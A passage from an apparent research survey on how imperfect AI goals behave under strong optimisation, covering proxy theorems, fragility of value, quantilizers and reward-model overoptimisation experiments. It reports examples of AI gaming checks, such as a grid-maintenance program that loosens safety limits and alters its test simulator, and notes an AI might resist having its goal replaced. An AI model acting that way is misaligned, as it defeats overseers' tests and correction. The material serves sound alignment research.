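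A ceiling sounds as if it should help, but it often doesn't. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity adds so little that the curve is practically a straight line over the range we can affect. We are then back with the 20 billion galaxies. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, common-sense utopia might get close to it, and the result depends on how good and bad things combine:

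- *Good and bad things are totalled separately, each with its own ceiling.* Suppose a single happy solar system gets more than halfway to the ceiling for good things, and the scale for bad things is a mirror image. A miserable solar system then gets more than halfway to the ceiling for bad things. A civilisation that fills every reachable star, with one solar system's worth of misery scattered through it, scores less than 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and fails to be mostly great.
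- *Bad things are subtracted from good ones before the ceiling applies.* This view is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness cancel out and are worth the same as extinction. Add one common-sense utopia around one star, and the whole future becomes mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They are counting types of view, so the number of fussy views need not sway someone who is confident in an easygoing one.

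People who are unsure which view is right have to put the views on a common scale, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this way of averaging as arbitrary, and the methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence.

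### Adding and multiplying

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They treat its value as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1:

V = f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × … × f<sub>n</sub>

Suppose a world's value is the product of ten factors, each at 0.7 of its best. Nothing has gone badly wrong, but the world has only about 3% of the value of the best one (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each factor at random, with every level between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

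They see the same pattern in ordinary lives. A person might have money, friends and interesting work but suffer from severe depression, and their wellbeing could be closer to the average than to the best. This is a good example of one bad factor outweighing many good ones, but it doesn't show that the factors multiply, because wellbeing could also be a sum in which depression counts for a lot.

If the factors are added instead of multiplied, small flaws reduce the total value much less. The average of ten factors at 0.7 is 0.7. With nine factors at 1 and one at 0, the product is 0 and the average is 0.9, so a world that is perfect in every way but one is worthless under the first formula and nearly ideal under the second. We can't work out from the formulas which verdict is right. Someone who thinks that a universe of endlessly repeated bliss is worthless will multiply and a hedonist won't,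 but each is choosing the formula that fits a view they already held.

Multiplication also works badly for harms. Two factors at −0.5 multiply to +0.25, so cruelty and misery together would count as good. Keeping every factor between 0 and 1 avoids this, but then no future can score worse than extinction. An average can represent a future worse than extinction. For example, nine factors at 1 and one at −20 average −1.1. So although merely omitting a value lowers the average only a little, the average should not reassure a designer who worries about machines that cause terrible suffering.

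The 3% also depends heavily on the attitude to risk built into the scale. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a world worth 0.028 is worse than a gamble with a 3% chance of the best future and a 97% chance of extinction. I doubt that many people living in a world with every factor at 0.7 would take that gamble. Using the tenth root of the product instead would rank all worlds in the same order but give this world a score of 0.7, so only a gamble with more than a 70% chance of the best future would be worth taking.

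### How hard people try

All of these scores compare a future with the best one possible, and people might score badly on the same test. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay from Forethought, is about whether humanity would aim at the good and achieve it. The essay describes people today as wanting more of the things they like, including their own power. It says few act as if they might be badly mistaken about morality and urgently want to find out whether they are.

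Rich people provide a rough test, because they can afford to pursue whatever they believe in. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, this would earn $800 billion a year, which they could give away without reducing their wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

A machine that sincerely optimises for the values people endorse might serve them better than people do, even with a flawed version of those values, because people pursue them weakly and divide their efforts among many other aims. In a related example from Forethought, Alice wants to own as many books as possible for their own sake, while Bob only wants to be well read. Alice will probably end up with far more books. Similarly, someone who wants knowledge or beauty for its own sake is likely to produce more of it than someone who wants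 it because it is useful.

In a very crude version of the argument, suppose that only the billionaires' gifts do any good and that every gift is perfectly aimed. A machine that spent the entire $800 billion on its own idea of the good would match those gifts if 6% of its spending went to things people value, and it might reach 6% even with a badly specified goal.

But the other 94% of the billionaires' income pays for factories and wages as well as yachts, so people lose out if the machine takes it. The machine's misdirected spending might also do harm. On the other hand, plenty of real gifts are badly aimed, so the donors are easier to outdo than the example assumes. The argument is strongest where a machine adds effort that nobody was making and takes few resources from other uses. A program that searches for drugs against neglected diseases comes close to this, but a machine that rules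 the world economy does not.

Forethought doesn't expect agreement among people to raise the human baseline very much. People with different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, a life designed for pleasure and a life designed to satisfy desires could look less and less alike. Forethought compares this to two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

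Better advice might not make people's values converge again. If there are moral truths, Forethought expects many of them to seem strange or even alien, and people could learn them without wanting to act on them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people would end up with exactly the same values. Even two committed utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

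Forethought is more hopeful about trade. A majority that wants a common-sense utopia and a minority that wants as much happiness as possible could divide the galaxies much as Bostrom suggested, with the majority taking the Milky Way and the minority taking the rest. This works less well between groups that want similar things. Two religions that each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, although an environmentalist could easily strike a bargain with either. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats, and if they carry out even a few, the damage could outweigh the gains. It requires several parties with some power, so it can't happen when a single optimiser controls everything.

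Forethought reports that MacAskill once expected the future, if humanity survives, to have on average less than 1% of the value it could have. After thinking about convergence and trade, he raised this to between 5% and 10%. This is a personal judgement about a future in which people have extremely capable AI advisers, so it isn't a baseline for unaided humans. If he is right, a machine that achieved 20% of the possible value would fall far short of the best future but still achieve at least twice what he expects.

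Forethought thinks it less likely than people often assume that humans would converge on good values while machines would not. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target, so if people did all arrive there, the cause would probably be something about morality itself, such as better arguments for the right view or some quality of good experiences that makes anyone who has them see their value. The same cause might lead machines there too. If there is no such cause, a stranger's values could be nearly as far from yours as a machine's. I think this argument neglects the possibility of partial agreement. People also share bodies, families and a fear of death, which may not make them agree about how to use galaxies but could be enough to rule out the worst uses.

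### Leaving other people alone

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith questions the habit of judging agents only by the worlds they would create. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith observes that, at least in theory, a utilitarian with enough power would be just as deadly, for the same reason as the pleasure machine.

He separates the fear that such machines will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments from the fear that they will fill the future with worthless things. To show the difference, he imagines a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on boxes of paperclips to keep in their garages. Most of us would find this odd but see no more reason to stop them than to stop a stamp collector. The usual objection to Clippy therefore seems to be less about paperclips than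 about what Clippy does to everyone else.

Clippy lacks niceness, by which Carlsmith means giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in the computer of a very slow alien civilisation. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to escape, even though they wanted a different kind of world.

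Niceness also involves respect for boundaries, such as the limits of a person's body, home or country. A machine that maximises welfare does not value these limits. If Jim spends his evenings half drunk in front of bad television and would be happier with Mozart, the machine has a reason to change his evenings for him. A machine that maximised knowledge or beauty would have similar reasons to interfere.

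This complicates the comparison with people. A doctor could save more lives by robbing her neighbours to pay for vaccines, but we don't conclude from her not doing so that she cares too little about children. Some of what looks like weak pursuit of a good is respect for other people, and a machine that achieves more of the good by disregarding that respect has not done better by our values.

Carlsmith agrees that there are limits to what people may do in their own homes, and that preventing torture or child abuse can justify breaking in. He also rejects the idea that every preference deserves to be satisfied, partly because some people are sadists. He doesn't claim to have a settled theory of which boundaries count, who owns what or how much the rich should pay in tax. Designers who wanted a machine to respect boundaries would have to give it some answer to these questions, so they would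 again face the problem of how exact its values must be. The values may not need to be as exact, though, because a machine that stays out of people's homes can have a mistaken idea of happiness without imposing it on them.

The respect for boundaries that Carlsmith describes is closer to a limit on the machine's own conduct than to one more good for it to maximise. A machine with the goal of minimising break-ins would break into one house to prevent two burglaries elsewhere.

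Giving people's interests a small weight in the goal might help, but that depends on the shape of the goal. Suppose a machine divides all resources between paperclips and people, and lets people's interests count for one hundredth as much. If both kinds of value grow in proportion to resources, every unit is worth 1 as paperclips and 0.01 as help for people, so people get nothing. Suppose instead that extra help matters less and less as people become better off, and write h for their share:

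score = (1 − h) + 0.01 ln h

This score is highest when h is 0.01, so people get 1% of everything, or 200 million galaxies out of 20 billion. A machine that cares very little about people could therefore still give them a future that most would love, provided that each extra galaxy they receive adds less to the score than the one before. If every galaxy added the same amount, the same weight would leave people with nothing.

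### People and the machine on one scale

The arguments about exactness and the human baseline support opposite conclusions, and the product model can combine them. Suppose that people try moderately hard at everything and get all ten factors to 0.7, while a machine's goal includes only nine of them. The table uses invented numbers to compare people with a cautious version of this machine and an extreme one.

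| | People | Cautious machine | Extreme machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine factors in the goal | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The factor left out | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| All ten multiplied | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0 |
| All ten averaged | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The cautious machine produces a better world than people do under both formulas, and one more than three times as good if the factors are multiplied, even though its goal omits a tenth of what matters. The extreme machine comes out ahead if the factors are added, but its world has no value if they are multiplied.

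Even when the factors are multiplied, the extreme machine can neglect one of them and still score higher than people. If the omitted factor fell from 0.7 to 0.1 while the other nine rose to 1, the product would be 0.1, more than three times what people achieve. The machine does worse than people only if the omitted factor falls below about 0.03. If the factors are added instead, the omitted one has to fall below −2, which would mean that the machine was doing serious harm and not just neglecting something.

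A person could therefore believe that value is very fragile and still prefer the machine, or believe that errors mostly do little harm and still fear it. Someone who multiplies goods together will care most about whether optimisation drives the omitted good to zero, while someone who adds them will worry about a machine that produces something terrible as a side effect. A machine might break into everyone's house to get its results and still score well in every row, so the table doesn't cover Carlsmith's objection.

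The table assumes that the omitted factor stays at 0.7 under the cautious machine and drops to 0 under the extreme one. In practice, its level would depend on how much the ten goods compete for the same time, money and matter. People might still have visits from friends if a machine improved their health, but probably not if it filled every waking hour with exercise.

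## Mathematical models: imperfect goals under stronger optimisation

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition between goods mathematically and shows when a machine that pursues only some of those goods leaves people worse off than before it started.

### Goods missing from the goal

In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are scarce, so past a certain point no attribute can rise unless another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The designers give the machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

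If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute the objective includes, and score slightly higher, so the state would not be final.

Whether people lose by this depends on how they value the goods. In a simple example, two goods, a and b, share 10 units of resources, so a + b = 10. If the true value is a + b, every division is worth 10, and a machine that pushes b to zero does no harm. Now suppose the true value is √a + √b, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The world starts with 1 unit of a and 9 of b, and the machine's goal is to raise a.

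| a (the machine's score) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

The machine's score rises with every row of the table. People gain until a and b are equal, then start to lose, and are worse off than at the start only once a passes 9. If a law set a floor of 3 for b, the machine would have to stop at a = 7 and b = 3, which is worth 4.4 to people, and they would end up better off than at the start even though its goal was wrong.

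Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad for people. This is often true where goods have diminishing returns, or where each extra unit takes more resources to produce than the last. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall very low. The loss then occurs whichever attributes the designers chose and whatever route the machine takes. If the omitted attribute can fall low enough, people can end up below any given level of value.

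Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then drops to about 14, when all resources go to those two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every possible pair of attributes, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the drop.

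These results compare the final world with the starting one, and in the model people can't change anything without the machine. Real communities would have changed in the meantime, for better or worse. The theorem therefore shows that the machine eventually undoes its own good work, but not that people pursuing the same goods by themselves would have done better.

### Changing the goal along the way

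If the designers had switched the machine off at 5 and 5, they would have had the best world available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this possibility by letting people inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or stop the machine.

If the machine can waste resources, inspections cannot rule out a loss, because the machine might destroy a large amount of b to gain a little of a before anyone looks. The only sure way to avoid a loss is then never to switch it on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, which means that it takes from an omitted good only to spend on a good in the proxy.

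With an efficient machine, people can guarantee a gain by naming the goods that currently matter most relative to what must be given up for them. With 1 unit of a and 9 of b, one more unit of a adds about 0.41 to the true value and one less unit of b subtracts about 0.17, so they name a. With 5 units of each, the same trade would add 0.21 and subtract 0.24, so they stop.

This is the most encouraging result in the model, but it has demanding conditions. People have to inspect the machine often relative to how fast it changes the world. The machine must also let them replace its goal, which it might resist if, as Bostrom argues, agents have a reason to protect their goals. At each inspection, people also need to know which goods matter most, including goods that nobody thought of when they first wrote the goal.

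Another remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything outside its goal, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the world of two goods, however, this rule would stop the machine from doing anything, because all 10 units are in use and a cannot rise while b stays at 9. The rule helps when there is waste to eliminate, or when the goal covers several goods that the machine can trade off against one another.

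In the model, the two remedies work best together. At each inspection, people name the good that matters most and the good that matters least, and the machine gives up some of the second to get more of the first while holding everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a machine leave alone the many things its designers never listed.

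### Every good on the list, at the wrong rate of exchange

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, doubts that designers could avoid the whole problem by including every good. His examples of proxies include test scores for education and step counts for health. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that he finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that leave something out. A proxy could respond to every good and still be simpler than what people value.

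Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion with a goal they call a tradeoff proxy. Like human value, it rises whenever any good rises, but it may trade one good for another at a different rate. A machine with this goal never gives up some of one good without gaining some of another. With enough optimisation, it reaches the frontier, the set of states in which no good can increase unless another decreases.

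However, the frontier can include some very bad states. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible amounts of each good are limited, some tradeoff proxy will take the world to the point on the frontier that people judge worst. No tradeoff proxy can guarantee a worse result.

They illustrate the theorem with a machine that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. Expensive ingredients mean fewer but better meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as the budget allows and satisfaction is at its lowest. This point scores highest under some goal that increases with both quantities, so owners who wanted a compromise might not get one, even though they included satisfaction in the goal.

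The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the exchange rate has to be. In the world of two goods with true value √a + √b, the loss depends on the kind of mistake. A designer who gives b half its proper weight, and writes √a + 0.5√b, gets 8 units of a and 2 of b, worth 4.24, or about 95% of the best possible 4.47. A designer who gets the weights almost exactly right but forgets diminishing returns, and writes a + 0.99b, gets 10 units of a and none of b, worth 3.16, or about 71% of the best. At least in this example, accounting for diminishing returns matters more than getting the weights exactly right.

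People are not on the frontier either. If they waste half their resources and have 1 unit of a and 4 of b, their world is worth 3.0, and optimising even the worst tradeoff proxy would give them a slightly better one, worth 3.2. The comparison reverses if true value is √a × √b, because the people's wasteful world is then worth 2 and the machine's is worth nothing.

Total disaster, where the machine reaches the worst possible state and not just the worst on the frontier, requires the set of possible states to have an odd shape. The frontier must include a state from which it is impossible to reduce one good without increasing another. Cross and colleagues give a rhombus as an example and concede that such shapes are not very natural.

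### A single wrong score

A goal can also be right about nearly every state of the world and badly wrong about one. To study this, Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser as something that changes the odds of different states. With no power it leaves the odds as they were. As its power grows, the average score by its own goal never falls, and with unlimited power the odds concentrate on the states it scores highest. The example they use most is the Boltzmann optimiser:

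P<sub>k</sub>(x) = p(x) e<sup>k g(x)</sup> / Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) e<sup>k g(y)</sup>

Here p(x) is the starting probability of state x, g(x) is the machine's score for it, and k is the optimising power. The sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If k is 5 and one state scores 0.2 more than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of the first state's probability to the second's by e<sup>1</sup>, or about 2.7.

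In one of their examples, two trains approach a junction where a machine controls two switches. Letting both trains go straight has a human value of 0.9. Turning only the second train delays it and is worth 0.7, and turning only the first is worth 0.4. If both trains turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The machine assigns the same values to the first three settings but scores the crash at 1.0.

The table gives the average human value at different levels of power. In the first two columns of results, all four settings start equally likely. In the last column, the crash starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other three settings share the rest equally.

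| Power | Right values, equal odds | Crash misvalued, equal odds | Crash misvalued, crash rare at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

When all four settings are equally likely, the faulty machine does harm from the start because it immediately finds the one it misvalues. When the crash is rare, the same fault stays hidden for a long time. Someone testing the machine at powers of 5 and 20 would see the railway improve, with almost the same results as under the right values. Yudkowsky predicted this pattern for Hibbard's smile machine, which he expected to look fine as long as it was weak.

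Cross and colleagues then ask how strict a test would have to be to keep out every machine like this. They call a goal catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it takes human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting odds. Suppose developers can make sure that a machine's scores match human values in all but a small fraction of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a test that allows even one wrong score will let in a catastrophic goal. The proof generalises the railway example by giving the worst state the top score and leaving all other scores unchanged. A network with 20 switches has about a million settings, so even a machine that agrees with people on 99.9999% of them could have a catastrophic goal.

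People who regard more states as perfect are better protected against the machine's errors. If they counted letting both trains go straight as perfect, and the machine scored it that way too, that setting would tie with the crash for the top score, and an optimiser could choose either. Disaster would be certain only if the machine mis-scored every perfect state as well as the worst one.

The test in this theorem limits how often the machine is wrong but not how wrong it can be, and the error at the junction is as large as the scale allows. A limit on the size of the errors would be far more useful, because a machine whose scores are all nearly right can't end up in a state much worse than the best one. But developers can use a sample of cases to estimate how often a machine errs, while its worst error may occur in a case that nobody sampled.

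Most of the real world changes by degrees rather than like a switch, so Cross and colleagues also model the world as a point in a box with any number of dimensions, which could represent the positions of many atoms. Human values and the machine's values both vary continuously. The developers choose a tolerance and check that the two differ by more than that in only a tiny share of cases. However small the tolerance and the share, and whatever people value, some catastrophic goal still passes this check. The main step in constructing such a goal is to copy the human values and add a very thin spike at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. Checking the worst state itself helps little, because the spike can be right beside it.

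The theorem proves only that such goals exist. Cross and colleagues say that the goal they construct is not particularly natural, and that they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They can't say how likely training is to produce a bad goal, because they don't know how often training leads to each possible goal. They consider assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it. A thinner spike is also harder to find, so a Boltzmann optimiser needs more power to reach it. The theorem does show that no test based on sampled cases can by itself prove that a machine would be safe under unlimited optimisation.

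However, common training methods may themselves produce another kind of small error. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables or she may only want to be healthy, and a system that learns from her choices can mistake the means for the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how harmful this can be in a world with three states. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the real goal gives a large reward but sends the machine back to the ordinary state for a long wait. Suppose the goal gives 200 and the machine can reach it about once in 100 steps, which gives people about 2 per step. If the learned goal wrongly assigns 10 to the stepping stone, the machine scores best by staying there forever, and people get −1 per step, the worst result possible. Marklund et al. prove that a standard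 method of learning from choices makes this mistake if people choose partly because of what they expect to happen later. Their theorem about severe harm covers only this small example, and they think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings.

### How much the designers would have to specify

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe goal must contain. They study goals that score only outcomes, regardless of how the machine brought them about. For example, a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to score the machine's actions, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people.

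Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between two levels. The first is the outcome with a robot whose controls are random, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the outcome with an extremely capable robot that has a random goal. It would rearrange the world to pursue that goal, which would probably be far worse. They think of the harmless level as the state of things before anyone deploys the machine, so "catastrophic" in this model means worse than how people manage today.

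One of their examples is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its goal is to have few power cuts and to pass regular safety tests in a simulator. Most cuts on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The program loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The grid now looks more reliable than it did under human management but is at serious risk of a huge blackout. A weak program could not have done this, since it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

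Once the designers see this trick, they can rule it out, but they have to write the goal before they know what will be possible. Suppose that all outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and that circumstances will allow only one group. The machine will find out which one and pick its highest-scoring outcome. The designers do not know which group it will be, so they need a good outcome to score highest in most of the groups. This takes about 1,000 times as much information as getting one group right.

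The general result gives a minimum for the number of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

D = t log<sub>2</sub>(t/u) + (1 − t) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − t)/(1 − u))

Here p is the average chance that a capable machine could bring about the easiest outcome to reach, if it tried. The threshold t is the lowest acceptable result, and u is roughly what people would get from a capable machine with an unrelated goal (strictly, the average plus half a standard deviation). If outcomes are hard to reach, p is small and the minimum is large. In the example of the groups, p is 1 in 1,000.

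Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum cannot be met in practice. For a program like the one that runs the grid, a full description of a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives numbers this large only under extreme assumptions. With t at 0.5 and u at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If the machine could reach any given outcome only once in a billion times, the minimum would be 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Reducing u raises the total slowly, since each halving adds only about half a bit to D. A safe goal could still need far more than the minimum, but the formula alone does not prove that the amount is impractical.

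The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns that one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Human values don't fit this assumption. A person who objects to being poisoned on Monday will also object on Tuesday, and a machine could infer one objection from the other. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version, in which all the outcomes in a group share a single value and only the values of different groups are independent. They argue that the minimum information needed would still be very large, provided that all the outcomes in a group are equally easy to reach. They call this an extreme form of generalisation and leave more realistic forms to future work. A machine that had learned broad patterns in what people care about could need much less information, so the argument probably depends mainly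 on the assumption of independence.

The designers in this model also fix the goal once, before the machine learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues expect that a machine could do better if people kept correcting it or if it asked them about outcomes it was unsure of. It is also unclear whether the analysis applies to today's AI models. Developers typically stop training before the score reaches its maximum and then freeze the model, so the finished model does not explicitly maximise anything, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

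### Stopping short of the maximum

Marklund and colleagues also prove a hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider a machine that chooses among plans by weighing how highly a plan scores against how far its choices depart from harmless default behaviour. A number λ sets the importance of the score. The machine's choices then follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to plans instead of states, with λ in place of k.

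The theorem is that even a goal with very little information about human values can make things better than at the start, as long as the machine optimises it gently enough. The theorem requires only that some default plans sometimes turn out better than others. The machine that raised a at the expense of b illustrates this. Its goal ignored one of the world's two goods, but people still gained 0.5 before the division passed 5 and 5.

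Goldilocks' Law also has limits. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable goal and a suitable λ exist for any amount of information. They do not prove that a particular developer's goal is suitable, and they give no way to calculate the right λ.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where to stop optimising. It relies on theorems about tails by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and their successors. These suggest that harder optimisation stays useful if very large amounts of the true good are more common than very large errors in the score, but can do harm if the errors are more common.

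An invented example shows how rare scoring errors can determine which plan a machine chooses. Suppose that the true value of plans follows a normal curve and almost never exceeds 5, and that the score is exact except for one plan in a million, which gets 1,000 extra points at random. A machine that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will almost certainly find a very good one. If it picks from ten million, it will almost certainly choose one of the roughly ten plans with faulty scores, which are no better on average than a plan chosen at random. Its makers could not have predicted this without knowing how common such errors were.

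Maier and colleagues think that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are so complicated that a goal leaves many directions in which the error can grow. This is a judgement, since the theorems cover only particular families of curves. As they say, no formula will give the stopping point when nobody can write down the true goal, but developers can look for it during optimisation if they have a better measure than the proxy to check against. Researchers have found it this way in training experiments. This works only if the optimisation pressure rises gradually. In the last column of the railway table, a developer who went from a power of 20 to 50 would see the average fall from 0.88 to 0.62 and could turn back, but one who went straight from 20 to 100 would get no warning before the crash.

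Another approach is to build a machine that doesn't maximise, such as the quantilizer Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. As Cross and colleagues describe it, a quantilizer selects an action from the top fraction q of all available actions. If q is one tenth and the choice within that tenth is random, the machine picks an action that scores well but rarely the one that scores highest.

At the railway junction where the crash starts at 1 in 1,000, the average human value depends on q as follows:

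| The machine picks from | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| The top half | 0.2% | 0.83 |
| The top tenth | 1% | 0.89 |
| The top hundredth | 10% | 0.81 |
| The top thousandth | 100% | 0.00 |

Choosing from the top tenth multiplies the chance of any action by ten at most, so an action that was rare to begin with stays fairly rare. This holds whatever the error in the goal, but the designers do need a sensible set of actions to start from. If all four settings at the junction were equally likely, the top half would consist of the crash and the best setting, with an average value of 0.45, which is worse than choosing at random from all four. The risk also builds up over time. With a crash rate of 1% per decision, the chance of at least one crash in 100 independent decisions would be about 63%.

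The same limit applies to very good actions. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans will choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if the goal is entirely correct and ranks that plan first. Marklund and colleagues note that any limit on a machine's capability reduces the value it can produce. The loss may be small for tasks that people already do fairly well, since picking from the better end of ordinary practice would still be an improvement. It is much larger for problems that nobody knows how to solve, because a quantilizer may almost never try the plans that would work.

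## Training experiments: scores that rise while the intended good falls

In a training experiment, researchers can make a model more capable, train it harder on the same score, or change what the score rewards. Any of these might make the intended good fall. To tell whether it has fallen, they need a measure of it that they don't use in training. This is usually a formula they wrote or another AI model's judgment, and only rarely human judgment.

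### Pushing a language model to please a reward model

Two experiments from 2022 are old by the standards of AI research, but later work still uses their designs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far developers can optimise a language model for a reward model's scores before its answers get worse.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

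They applied the pressure either through reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, or through best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a request and the proxy picks its favourite. The measure of pressure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when every answer is as likely as it was at the start and grows as those probabilities change. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score, R, follows two simple curves:

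best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation undoes the improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
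| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

The answers improve quickly at first, as Goldilocks' Law would suggest under gentle pressure, and then slowly get worse. The answer chosen as the best of 60,000 is still better than one picked at random. By these formulas, the whole gain disappears at twice the peak value of d for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak value for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

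With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher. Using a larger language model made little difference to over-optimisation. The model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about training pressure and proxy quality, but very little about capability, because it tested only two sizes of language model.

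Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also note that the gold model can't reveal errors in human judgement. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same feedback might have given that behaviour a high score.

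The same rise and fall occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

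More data helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They varied both the pressure and the amount of data, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K passes roughly log M, extra pressure adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the gains shrink from one round to the next.

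### Larger networks and sudden drops

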